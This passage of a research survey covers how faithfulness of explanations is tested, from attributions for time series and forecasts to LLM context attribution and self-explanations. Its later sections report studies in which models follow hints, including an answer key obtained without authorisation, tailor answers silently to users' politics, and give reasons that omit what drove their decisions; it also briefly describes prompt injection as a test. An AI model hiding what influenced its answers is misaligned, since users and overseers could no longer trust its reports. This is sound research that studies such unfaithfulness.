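M is a grid of ones and zeros that marks the cells to shrink, ⊙ multiplies cell by cell, and the expectation averages over random grids that include the cell being scored. The program draws one grid for each step along the path, so an explanation takes only about 0.04 seconds. The attributions no longer add up to the change in output, because each grid leaves different readings in place.

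On the hospital data, choosing individual cells at random instead of segments gave a CPD of 0.350 to 0.354, compared with 0.366 for segments and 0.342 for ordinary Integrated Gradients. The standard errors are about 0.02, so the benefit of segments is small on this data.

Jang and colleagues also tested the methods on artificial data with known answers. On one dataset, ContraLSP had higher precision than TIMING (0.970 against 0.926) and almost twice the recall (0.851 against 0.434), but TIMING had the higher CPD (0.208 against 0.158). They suggest that the model may not use the planted points. That is possible, but they do not check which points it does use, so the result does not show whether CPD or the known answer is the better guide.

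### Results that depend on the class

A removal test can also work for one class and fail for another. In *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) tested five explanation methods on two types of network and four public datasets, including engine noise and measurements from chip manufacturing. They used six kinds of replacement as well as fixed values from −2 to 2.

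Their degradation score removes points from most to least important, then from least to most important, and averages the gap between the two probability curves. A good ranking gives a positive score. To detect differences between two classes, they subtract half the gap between the classes' average scores:

$$\mathrm{DS}_c=\overline{\mathrm{DS}}-\tfrac12\big|\overline{\mathrm{DS}}_1-\overline{\mathrm{DS}}_0\big|$$

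With equal numbers of test examples from each class, the adjusted score is the score of the worse class. On one of the engine datasets, an explanation method that removes one part at a time scored 0.205 on average when zeros replaced the removed points, the best result for that network. Its adjusted score was −0.001, so one class scored about 0.41 and the other about 0. With the same explanations, the average would have been 0.37 if 90% of the test examples had come from the first class, and 0.04 if 90% had come from the second.

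Baer and colleagues suspect that the classifiers associate the replacement value with one of the classes. For example, a flat stretch at zero may look like a healthy engine. Replacing evidence of a fault with zeros would then change the prediction, but if the classifier already predicts a healthy engine, the zeros would only reinforce that prediction. The same could happen in a hospital model where average readings indicate a healthy patient. Replacing readings with averages would hardly test the model's explanations when it predicts that a patient is healthy, though it would still test its explanations of alarms.

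In *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, the same group then tested whether explanations really are worse for some classes, using data they built with known answers. They planted one pattern (a level shift, a pulse, a wave or a trend) in each series of 150 noisy values. In four of the eight datasets, the pattern was twice as large in class 1 as in class 0, and in the other four it was twice as long. They compared gradients, Integrated Gradients and one-at-a-time removal on two types of network.

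Explanations were better for class 1 in seven of the eight datasets when judged by the planted positions, but better for class 0 in six of the eight when judged by removal. For waves of different sizes, explanations from one-at-a-time removal on one network scored 0.31 for class 0 and 0.68 for class 1 against the planted positions. In the removal test that replaced values with zeros, they scored 0.56 for class 0 and 0.23 for class 1. Across individual series, the average correlation between the two kinds of score ranged from −0.18 to 0.29, depending on the dataset and class.

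Neither kind of score is clearly correct. Baer and colleagues note that a classifier may use only the edges of a level shift, in which case a faithful explanation would miss most of the planted window. If they standardised each series separately after planting the pattern, the classifier could also have identified the class from the size of the background noise. A removal score near zero is also ambiguous, because it can mean that neither order of removal changed the prediction or that both changed it equally.

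Deployed models usually have no known correct explanation to compare with, so a removal score does not prove that an explanation found the evidence in the data. It supports a narrower statement, such as "replacing these six readings with the patient average lowers the predicted risk by 0.2". Such statements are more useful if testers report each class separately and repeat the test with several replacements. If a method scores best only for one class or only when readings are replaced with zeros, the ranking probably reflects the test rather than the methods.

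### Sales, weather and other forecasts

A forecasting model has no predicted class, so testers measure how far its forecast moves. In *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?*, Kechyn (2026) studied a network trained on 174,685 series of grocery sales, each for one product in one shop. The network uses 90 days of sales and promotions to forecast the next 16 days. Kechyn sampled 30 series at random, hid the inputs in order of attributed importance, and compared how far the forecast moved with how far it moved when the inputs were hidden in random order. Kechyn also ran the test in reverse, restoring inputs to a blank series.

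The attributed order did better on average in both tests. The mean gap was 0.217 for hiding inputs (p = 0.00003) and 0.271 for restoring them (p = 0.003). But the gap varied widely between series, with standard deviations of 0.24 and 0.44. If the gaps follow a bell curve, the explanation does no better than chance for about one series in five in the first test and about one in four in the second. A shop manager who asks about one product can't tell from the average whether the explanation for that product is better than chance.

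The study mainly proposes a different kind of explanation, which reveals groups of inputs, such as the recent trend and promotions, in a fixed order and credits each group with the resulting change in the forecast. These contributions add up exactly to the forecast minus its baseline value, but they depend on the order, as they did for the two words in "not good". The removal test seems to have used a separate ranking based on SHAP, so it provides little evidence about whether the group contributions are faithful.

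A random order is also easy to beat in forecasting, because some readings matter for almost any forecaster. *NVExplain* (Li, Ravikiran and Gautam, 2026) replaced the readings that each method ranked highest with averages. A forecast step passed if this changed it by at least a minimum amount, and by clearly more than replacing random or low-ranked readings did. With TimeSHAP's rankings, 99% of steps passed on data from electricity transformers, but only 44% passed on records of influenza-like illness.

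Their own method, which measures how much the model's internal state changes as the input window moves forward, passed for 99% and 67% of steps on those datasets and 96% on weather data. But the published formula adds up these changes over successive time steps, and none of them can be negative, so the scores can only increase from one end of the window to the other. This puts the readings in the same order for every series and every forecast step. If the experiments used this formula, a fixed order that ignores the particular forecast can pass the test almost every time. Ranking readings by how recent they are would be a more demanding comparison than a random order.

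Zhao and colleagues' TempShap gives each input reading a separate Shapley value for each step of the forecast, rather than a single score. Averaging the sizes of these values over the forecast steps shows when in the past a variable matters, and averaging them over past times shows how its influence changes as the forecast reaches further ahead. On artificial data with signals centred at positions 9.5 and 17.5 in a 24-step window, the method located them at 9.7 and 17.0.

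The timing was less distinct on real data. Zhao and colleagues summarised each timing profile by its average position, which would be 11.5 if every time step mattered equally. For nine forecasters of weather, transformer temperature and exchange rates, the average ranged from 11.4 to 14.3, and most profiles were nearly flat. The results for the forecast steps were more informative. In two of the three weather models, the ranking of variables did not settle until 16 or 17 steps ahead, so a ranking for the next hour would be a poor guide to the forecast for the next day.

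TempShap's scores describe the forecast's error, because the quantity that it divides among the cells is

$$v(S)=-\big(Y-\hat Y_S\big)^2$$

where Y is the value that actually occurred and Ŷ_S is the forecast when only the cells in S are present. A reading that raises a sales forecast gets a positive score if sales turned out high and may get a negative one if they turned out low, although it affected the forecast in the same way. The scores are therefore available only after the event, and they are better suited to finding out why a forecast went wrong than to explaining it to someone who has to act on it.

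TempShap's ranking did well in removal tests that replaced removed cells with averages, partly because it uses the sign of these scores. Removing cells in this order takes out the helpful ones first and leaves the misleading ones, which make the forecast worse. When the replacements were instead predicted from the remaining cells, ranking the same scores by size alone worked better.

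## Explaining text that a language model generates

Each token in a generated passage is a separate output to explain. Each token also becomes part of the input for the next, so a word in the prompt can influence the end of an answer through something the model wrote in the middle. Prompts can have hundreds of sentences, so removal tests take a lot of computation. When a tester removes the source of a statement from the prompt, the model may still make the statement because it learned the fact in training.

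### One number for a whole statement

Instead of explaining each token separately, most methods explain the probability of a whole statement. The log probabilities of its tokens add up:

$$\log p(R \mid C)=\sum_t \log p(r_t \mid C, r_1,\dots,r_{t-1})$$

Here C is the prompt and R is the response, made up of tokens r₁, r₂ and so on. The probability of R given C is the probability of that exact wording. If removing a sentence from the prompt makes the model write "a third" instead of "33%", the probability of the original response falls even though the new response means the same thing.

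*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses this number to find which parts of the supplied documents led a model to make a statement. The paper distinguishes this from ordinary citation, which looks for passages that support the statement. If a model misreads a sentence and makes a false claim, the misread sentence caused the claim even though no passage supports it.

ContextCite is similar to LIME. It removes each source in the context, usually a sentence, with a probability of one half, and computes the probability that the model would still generate the original response. After repeating this several times, it fits a linear function to the log odds of the response, with a penalty that sets most of the weights to zero. The remaining weights are the attributions. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, the context had 98 sentences. An ordinary linear fit would need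 at least 99 runs of the model, but ContextCite needed only 32 because two sentences accounted for most of the effect.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on summaries of news articles and on two sets of questions about Wikipedia articles, using Llama 3 8B and Phi-3-mini. With 32 runs, it matched or beat leave-one-out, attention, gradients and textual similarity. Attention came close on Llama but did badly on Phi. One of the two measures was how well the scores predict the effect of random removals, which favours ContextCite because it is fitted to removals of the same kind.

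Prompt injection provides a stronger test. In this attack, someone hides an instruction in a document so that the model obeys it instead of the user. If the attack works, the hidden instruction must have caused the change in the response, so the right explanation is known even for an ordinary model. ContextCite ranked the instruction first in more than 95% of cases.

If a model answers from memory, ContextCite should give every source a score near zero, but a source that the model used can also score near zero. Suppose a document states that Canberra is the capital of Australia. Removing that sentence barely changes the probability of "Canberra", because the model learned the fact in training. The score correctly shows that the response didn't need the sentence, but the model may still have used it. The probability also barely changes when two documents contain the same fact and a tester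 removes only one.

### Credit that passes through earlier steps

ContextCite leaves the earlier part of a response in place when it explains a later statement, which hides some of the prompt's influence. Suppose a user asks which country a film's director comes from, and the model writes the director's name and then the country. A scoring method gives 0.7 of the credit for the country to the name and 0.3 to the word "country" in the question. It gives all the credit for the name to the film's title.

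Scoring only the prompt gives the title 0 and "country" 0.3, and leaves out the 0.7 credited to the director's name in the response. Tracing that credit back through the name gives the title 0.7. Removing the title from the prompt can also fail to show that it matters, because the model can still work out the country as long as the director's name remains in the response.

Walker and Ewetz (2025) trace these indirect routes in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*. Their method, CAGE, starts from any method that scores all the earlier text for each generated token or sentence, so AttnLRP could also supply the scores. CAGE sets negative scores to zero and divides the others by their sum, so that the credit for each generated item adds up to one. If A is the table of these shares, the total credit is

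$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I-A)^{-1}$$

where I is the identity matrix. A contains the direct routes, A² the routes with one step in between, and so on. The sum is finite because each item depends only on earlier ones. In the film example, A gives "country" its 0.3 and A² gives the title its 0.7.

To test CAGE, Walker and Ewetz removed sentences from the prompt in order of attributed importance and measured how quickly the probability of the original output fell. They used MorehopQA, whose questions take several steps to answer, and Facts, where the model has to list some of the facts in the prompt. Across these two datasets, five scoring methods, two models of 8 billion parameters and two measures, CAGE beat the corresponding direct scores in all 40 comparisons, by 11% on average. It also did better in all 40 comparisons on smaller models and all 40 on arithmetic problems.

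These comparisons are not independent, since both measures use the same kind of removal curve. Some differences are also tiny. On Facts, one score improved only from 0.185 to 0.184, while the largest gains came from methods that replace whole sentences. Still, the results all point in the same direction, which is good evidence that indirect routes matter for these tasks.

The researchers also knew which sentences in the arithmetic problems were relevant, because they had inserted the words "Unrelated sentence." between the original sentences. They counted how many of the relevant sentences received between half and one and a half times an equal share of the credit. CAGE did better in 17 of 20 comparisons, with an average gain of 40%, the figure in the paper's abstract. But explanations score higher on this measure when they divide credit evenly, and a model may well rely on one relevant sentence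 more than another.

CAGE gives sentences that made the answer less likely a score of zero instead of a negative score. It also requires the prompt's shares for each generated token to add up to one, even if the model answered from memory and hardly used the prompt. CAGE therefore can't show that an answer came from training, whereas ContextCite sometimes can. Walker and Ewetz found that without these restrictions, scores could grow very large or cancel out. They did not compare CAGE with ContextCite or other surrogate models.

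### Long chains of reasoning

Indirect routes matter most in reasoning models, which write many intermediate steps before they answer. In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) explain each step in terms of the steps before it. Their method, AttriCoT, removes one sentence of the question or one reasoning step at a time and measures how much the probability of each later step changes. Each removal takes one run of the model, which scores all the later steps. For a five-sentence question and a 50-step chain, 55 removals yield 1,475 scores.

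Wei and colleagues tested AttriCoT on four open reasoning models and five datasets. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, its removal scores were up to 15–30% better, depending on the model, than those of Thought Anchors, an earlier method that masks sentences. The improvement over prompting a language model for the scores was 70–165%.

AttriCoT fits a linear model to its measurements, but by default it makes only one removal for each unknown weight. Without a penalty on the weights, the fit returns the leave-one-out effects. If a chain works out a total and later repeats it, removing either copy leaves the other, so both may get low scores. AttriCoT also keeps the rest of the chain fixed. Other researchers let the model rewrite the chain after each change, which can reveal indirect effects but takes far more computation.

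*Tracing the Evidence* (2026) follows routes of every length in models that read both images and text. It adds up the credit that reaches a token from earlier ones (In) and the credit that flows from it to the answer (Out), and scores the token as

$$u = (1+\mathrm{In})\times\mathrm{Out}$$

In the film example, if long routes count as much as short ones, the title scores 0.7 and the director's name scores 1.4. The name ranks first because the evidence from the title passes through it. These scores are useful for finding the steps where a model combines evidence, but they no longer divide a fixed total among the inputs.

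CAGE does not produce negative scores, but *DeltaTrace* (2026) proposes signed attributions for reasoning models. It has separate rules for attention and for Gated DeltaNet, a type of layer that some models use instead of attention.

### Sources that matter in combination

All the methods so far in this section give each source one number, which can't capture how words combine in phrases such as "not good". *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar example, the review "Her acting never fails to impress", in which "never" and "fails" each sound negative but together express praise. Suppose, for simplicity, that the model's score is 1 if both words or neither are present, and −1 if only one is. The Shapley value of each word is then 0, although the two words together determine the score.

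SPEX expresses the output as a sum over groups of inputs:

$$f(m)=\sum_k (-1)^{\langle m,k\rangle}F(k)$$

Here m records which inputs are present, k is a group, and ⟨m,k⟩ counts the group's members that are present. Removing one member flips the sign of that group's term. In the simplified review, F is 1 for the pair "never" and "fails" and 0 for every other group.

To find the few groups with large coefficients, SPEX uses an error-correcting code to choose which inputs to remove. It then identifies the groups in the way a receiver recovers a message from a noisy signal. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reports that this takes about 20,000 runs for 100 inputs. The number of runs grows with the logarithm of the number of inputs, so 1,000 inputs need about 30,000.

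Kang and colleagues measured how well each explanation predicted the model's output when random inputs were missing. On long inputs, SPEX did up to 20% better than methods that score inputs one at a time. For one question with 128 sentences of context, the group of three sentences with the largest coefficient was exactly the group that human annotators had marked as necessary. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) objects that such annotations are flat lists, which makes them a doubtful check on how inputs combine. Agreement with the annotations is also evidence only that an explanation is plausible.

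GPT-4o mini gave the wrong answer 92.1% of the time to a changed version of the trolley problem, in which the trolley is moving away from the five people. SHAP attributed the error mainly to the two uses of the word "trolley". According to SPEX, both uses of "trolley", together with "pulling" and "lever", lowered the probability of the right answer as a group. Kang and colleagues suggest that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle. One could test this by telling the same story with a train and a switch.

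Butler and colleagues developed ProxySPEX, which needs about a tenth of the computation that SPEX does. They found that when a large group matters, the smaller groups inside it usually matter too. Decision trees are good at learning this pattern, so ProxySPEX trains a set of them to imitate the language model on prompts with missing parts and uses the trees to identify the important groups. For 100 inputs, the experiments used roughly 1,300 to 5,300 runs. ProxySPEX predicted outputs 15% to 25% better on average than a sparse linear model, the kind that ContextCite uses. With so few runs, SPEX beat the linear model in removal tests on only one of four datasets.

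The extra accuracy justifies going from 32 runs to thousands for some questions but not others. A linear model may be enough to find the one document behind a claim, but not to find three facts that the language model needed together. All these fits also describe the language model's output on prompts with a lot of text missing. If each of 100 sentences has an even chance of removal, almost every test prompt lacks between 35 and 65 of them. A function can predict the output well on these prompts and still be wrong about the effect of removing one sentence from the complete prompt.

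Random removal can fail completely on very long documents. *Focus-LIME* (2026) tested explanations of GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 on CUAD, a collection of legal contracts. Ordinary LIME had a removal score of 0 for both models. Focus-LIME first uses a smaller, cheaper model to narrow the document down to a few promising parts, then tests only those parts on the target model. With the best of the smaller models, it scored 0.481 for GPT-4o and 0.524 for DeepSeek. Using the target model for both stages raised the scores only to 0.489 and 0.535. The small model's own explanations scored 0, so the target model was still needed for the second stage.

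These methods also require new removals for every response. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) aims to avoid this by learning in advance how a model's attention weights relate to the effects of removal.

### Tests that keep different amounts of text

Soft removal, which removes words only partly or only some of the time, can also test explanations of generated text. Zhao and Shan adapted it for this purpose in 2024 when they introduced ReAGent, an explanation method that replaces words with likely alternatives from a second language model. Their sufficiency test keeps each word with a probability equal to its attribution and sets the embeddings of the other words to zero. It then compares the model's probabilities for all possible next tokens with the original ones.

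Huang and Chan (2026) point out in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* that a test that keeps more words when their scores are higher favors methods that give high scores overall. Suppose one method gives four words scores of 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, and another gives them 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Both rate the first word twice as important as each of the others. But the test keeps an average of two words for the first method and half a word for the second, so the first will usually look more faithful.

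The effect was large when they applied the original sufficiency test to film reviews, using a Llama model:

| Scores | Words kept on average | Sufficiency (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random | 80 | 0.132 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |

Grad-ELLM is the paper's own method. Value Zeroing measures the effect of setting a token's vector to zero inside the network. Random scores ranked second out of eight, apparently because they kept the most words.

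The correction raises every score to a power α, chosen so that the average equals a fixed share π:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}s_i^{\alpha}=\pi$$

where m is the number of words. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and compute the area under the resulting curve. On the film reviews, this moved random scores from second place to last. Attention and Value Zeroing, previously the bottom two, became the top two, and Grad-ELLM lost first place.

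Fixing the amount of text makes comparisons fairer, but it doesn't remove every effect of scale. In the example with four words, the first method already keeps half the text. To keep half with the second, α has to be about 0.33, which turns its scores into 0.59, 0.47, 0.47 and 0.47. The two methods originally gave the words the same relative importance, but the test now uses nearly equal scores for the second.

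Grad-ELLM combines attention with gradients. At each layer, it multiplies a token's attention weight by the vector that the token contributes, and weights the result by how strongly each number in the layer's output affects the next token. It sets negative totals to zero. Across five datasets, it had the best average comprehensiveness for both models tested. For one model, the lead was small, at 0.520 against 0.517. For the other, it came from a single dataset of yes-or-no questions, where scores were several times higher than on the other four. On those four, attention and Value Zeroing did better on average.

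No method was clearly best on sufficiency. The methods generally beat random scores only when the test kept more than about half of the text. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the methods rank the top words badly or the models need a lot of context to do the task.

### When only the text is available

Most of these methods need the probability of a given response, and some need gradients or attention weights, but many commercial models return only text. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) studies this case. Its method, ESCI, trains a small network to distinguish a model's real prompt-response pairs from mismatched ones. A second network then learns to pick the prompt sentences that make a given response sentence fit best.

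Training ESCI takes 20,000 queries to the language model, after which an explanation takes none. A version of LIME that also works from text alone needed 1,000 queries per prompt, so ESCI uses fewer queries in total after 20 prompts. That comparison is generous, because the prompts had only about 15 sentences each. If the provider reports probabilities and 32 runs are enough for ContextCite, ESCI uses fewer queries only after 625 prompts.

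For the test, language models wrote short biographies from lists of facts. The researchers kept or removed the facts that each method selected, had the model write a new biography, and checked whether it preserved a chosen sentence from the original. They measured this by logical implication, similarity of meaning and, on open models, the probability of the original sentence.

ESCI did much better than random selection on all three measures, but the text-only version of LIME beat it on all three. Simply matching words between the facts and the biography also beat ESCI on two of them. The exact figures may be unreliable, because on the implication measure, keeping the selected facts gave scores exactly 0.18 higher for Gemma than for Llama with each of ESCI, LIME, word matching and explanations by Gemini. Separate experiments are unlikely to produce such identical gaps by chance.

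The original sentence often kept a substantial score after the selected facts were removed. Rezaee and colleagues attribute this to memory, since a model can fill the gap with plausible text. The implication measure may also contribute. It allows only "implied" or "contradicted", so a new biography that never mentions the sentence's claim can still score well above zero.

ESCI takes little computation because it learns from many past responses and doesn't test the one it explains. It can detect that a fact about someone's birthplace usually goes with a sentence about where they were born. But the fact and the sentence would match just as well if the model had already learned the birthplace in training and didn't use the fact in the prompt. To find out whether the model used that fact, the user still has to remove or change it and run the model again.

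## Testing what a model says about its own reasons

The easiest way to get an explanation from a language model is to ask for one. A model that refuses a loan may write that the applicant has too much debt. This self-explanation can be plausible without being faithful. If it is faithful, changing the debt should affect the decision, and changing something the explanation leaves out should not.

In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) insert a word into the input and run the model again. If the answer changes and the new explanation doesn't mention the word, the explanation fails the test.

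*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Qwen2.5-72B. The model was given a text in which a man was sweeping the ground while someone else entered a building, and it had to judge whether the man was outdoors. It put a probability of 99.8% on "neutral", meaning that the text doesn't settle the question. When the researchers changed "building" to "greyish building", it put 93.8% on "entailment", meaning that the man must be outdoors. Its explanation was that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors. But the man was sweeping the ground in the original text too, so that can't be why the answer changed.

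### Hints that go unmentioned

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) started this line of work by testing chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. In some prompts, the user suggested an answer. In others, the correct option in every worked example was A. These cues systematically shifted the models' answers, but the chains of thought didn't mention them.

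Turpin and colleagues also asked ambiguous questions about two people from different social groups, adding weak evidence that could justify choosing either one. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) similarly asked GPT-3.5 whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified as a nurse. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When they swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it chose the older candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and character, but never gender.

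Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) extended the hint test to reasoning models. They added six kinds of hint to exam questions and looked at the cases where the hint changed the answer. The disclosure rate, the share of those cases in which the reasoning acknowledges the hint, was 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026).

Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the disclosure rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. But these rates depend heavily on who judges the reasoning. Young used Claude Sonnet 4 as one judge. The alternative was a keyword search, with a panel of three models for cases where it found nothing:

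| Hint | Disclosed, by Claude Sonnet 4 | Disclosed, by keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Answer the grading program expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Answer key obtained without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor's opinion ranks first in one column and second from last in the other. Claude had to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint, while the keyword search counted any matching phrase. A model that wrote "the professor says B, but I'll work it out myself" and then chose B would pass the keyword search.

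The wording of the hint matters too. DeepSeek-R1 disclosed 74.8% of hints in this study, almost twice the earlier figure, and Young suspects that more explicit hints are part of the reason. Young also describes results from Cornish and Rogers (2025), who found that the same model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

A disclosure rate also doesn't show how often hints change a model's answer. Qwen3.5-27B disclosed 68.3% of the hints that changed its answer, a far higher share than Seed-1.6-Flash. But hints changed Qwen3.5-27B's answer about twice as often, so both models followed a hint without disclosing it in roughly 14% of runs.

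Users who see only the final answer learn even less. Keywords related to the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young interprets this difference as suppression, but a simpler explanation is that the prompt asked the model to select an answer, not to justify it.

### Opinions, tools and loan applications

Exam hints are artificial, and newer tests use influences that are more likely to occur in deployment. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tests whether 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GLM 5.2, adapt their answers to a user's views. One scenario concerns a county vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The user's politics appear either in the user's message or in text returned by a tool, and the model either gets a plain summary of them or has to infer them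 from raw material such as emails.

The reasoning passed only if it stated the decision to tailor the answer, because a model can mention the user's politics without stating that it acted on them. All 15 models stated this decision less often when the same text came from a tool rather than the user, and also when they had to infer the preference. The gap between user messages and tool results ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B.

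Gema and colleagues then instructed the models to name the source of each relevant piece of information and state how it shaped the answer. This narrowed the gap in silent tailoring between the two sources for seven models and widened it for four. For the three Qwen models, the gap narrowed mainly because silent tailoring to user messages became more common.

Some of the silent answers may match the user's views by coincidence. The cues come in opposite pairs, such as liberal and conservative, so a model that ignored them and always took the same side would match half of them. Gema and colleagues exclude cases in which the model took a firm position without any cue. This reduces coincidental matches, but it doesn't prove that the cue caused each remaining match.

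Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, use statistics to account for coincidence. They have a language model propose features of an application that might affect the decision, then write one version of each application with the feature and one without. If the feature has no effect, the decision should flip about equally often in each direction. On 2,500 loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. In one pair, the model treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other.

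In hiring, QwQ-32B favoured candidates with Spanish language skills by 4 points without citing those skills, and several models favoured women or candidates with Black-sounding names. These results show that a feature affected decisions overall, but not which decisions it affected. Some decisions may have flipped at random, and in those cases the model was right not to cite the feature.

### Holding a model to its own list

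The tests so far check for influences that a model leaves out of its explanation. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, check the reasons it does give. They ask a model to classify a film review and to list the words without which nobody could tell the sentiment. They then replace those words with a redaction marker and ask it to classify the review again in a new session, so it can't draw on the earlier conversation. The explanation passes if the model now answers "unknown". This test resembles comprehensiveness, except that the model chooses the words and the tester doesn't need its probabilities.

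In a second version, the model itself redacts the text. In a third, it edits the text so that its own answer would change. For example, Llama 2 70B rejected a biology graduate for a software job. When asked for such an edit, it changed the degree to computer science, and it accepted the edited CV in a new session.

The most faithful kind of explanation varied by model and task. On film reviews, it was edits for Llama 2, word lists for Mistral 7B and redactions for Falcon 40B. Llama 2 70B's word lists were faithful on two of the four datasets, but not on film reviews. All these models date from 2023, so the test is more useful now than the rankings.

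These tests can be too easy to pass. A model that redacted the whole review would always pass, although Madsen and colleagues saw no model do this. A model might also answer "unknown" only because the text has gaps, which testers could check by redacting the same number of random words. Nor does a model need self-knowledge to turn a good review into a bad one, because the edit would change almost any reader's verdict. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) therefore makes a useful addition by measuring how small the edit is.

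### Comparing effects with mentions

The simple insertion test has a similar loophole. An explanation that repeats the whole input never fails to mention the inserted word. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, close it by asking whether explanations mention influential words more often than words with little effect. They measure a word's effect by the total variation distance between the model's class probabilities before and after the insertion, P and Q:

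$$\mathrm{TVD}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_c |P(c)-Q(c)|$$

The score is the correlation between this distance and whether the explanation mentions the word. Llama 2 70B failed the simple test less often on common-sense questions (24.1% of cases) than on sentence pairs (29.3%), but its correlation was also lower on the common-sense questions, at 0.083 compared with 0.411. Its explanations of the common-sense answers mentioned most inserted words, whether or not the words affected the answer.

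Correlation has a weakness too, because it depends on how many of the inserted words change the answer. Suppose explanations mention 80% of the words that change the answer and 20% of those that don't. If half of 100 inserted words change the answer, the correlation is 0.60. If only ten do, it is 0.41, although the explanations are no worse. Siegel and colleagues (2025) propose a measure without this problem. For both short and long explanations, it compares how often they mention words that change the answer with how often they mention words that don't. Across 75 models, larger models did better on every measure in the paper.

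Matton and colleagues apply the same idea to concepts, such as a person's age or wealth, instead of single words. A second language model rewrites the question to change or remove one concept. The concept's effect is the resulting change in the distribution of answers, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The faithfulness score is the correlation between these effects and how often explanations cite each concept.

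One question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale. One asks for help with measurements, the other checks the oven, and the model has to say who is "generally incompetent":

| Concept | GPT-3.5: effect | GPT-3.5: cited | GPT-4o: effect | GPT-4o: cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37 | 100% | 0.03 | 100% |
| The event they signed up for | 0.04 | 2% | 0.03 | 0% |
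| Their wealth | 0.28 | 2% | 0.64 | 0% |

GPT-4o almost always answered "undetermined" and explained that the question was ambiguous. But when Matton and colleagues removed the mention of the men's wealth, it often chose the man asking for help, although the question was just as ambiguous. They suspect that safety training makes the model avoid judgements when a question mentions a social group, and that its explanations leave this out.

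GPT-4o scored −0.34 on this question and GPT-3.5 scored 0.72, even though GPT-3.5 hardly ever cited wealth, the second-largest influence on its answers. The correlation can therefore be high even when a model's explanations leave out a major influence. Over 30 such questions, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56, but the margins of error are too wide to be sure of the order. On medical exam questions, the scores were between 0.30 and 0.50.

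### Consistency between outputs

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that all of these tests measure self-consistency, not faithfulness. The tests compare one output with another, and a model could produce its answer and a matching explanation through unrelated internal processes. Parcalabescu and Frank consider self-consistency necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

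They also ran existing tests on the same 11 models and found large disagreements between the tests. On sentence pairs, Llama 2 7B passed 1% of the time with biasing hints and 65% with inserted words. GPT-2 passed the hint test 100% of the time because it barely reacts to changes in its input, so there was no influence to disclose. Their own measure, CC-SHAP, compares the SHAP values of the input words for the answer with those for the explanation. This gives a more detailed picture of how the model uses its input, but it doesn't check what the explanation claims. An explanation could depend on the word "she" exactly as much as the answer does without mentioning gender.

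As with attributions, claims about the model's computation need other evidence. But many self-explanations make claims about behaviour, which we can refute by changing the input. For example, we can see without looking inside GPT-3.5 that its explanations of the nurse question leave out gender.

If a hint changed the answer and the explanation leaves it out, the explanation is incomplete in that case. An explanation that mentions the hint may still leave out other influences, such as the order of the options. After a single run, it is less certain that the hint caused the change, because the answer might have changed anyway. Atanasova and colleagues acknowledge that an inserted word can also direct the model to other words, which then determine the answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that models are sensitive to the wording of prompts, and that asking for an explanation can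 itself make their answers less accurate.

### Incomplete explanations that help prediction

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Even an incomplete explanation may help people predict what the model will do next, though early evidence was discouraging. Madsen and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Chen, Zhong and colleagues, who found no correlation between how convincing people found a model's self-explanations and how well they could use them to predict its behavior.

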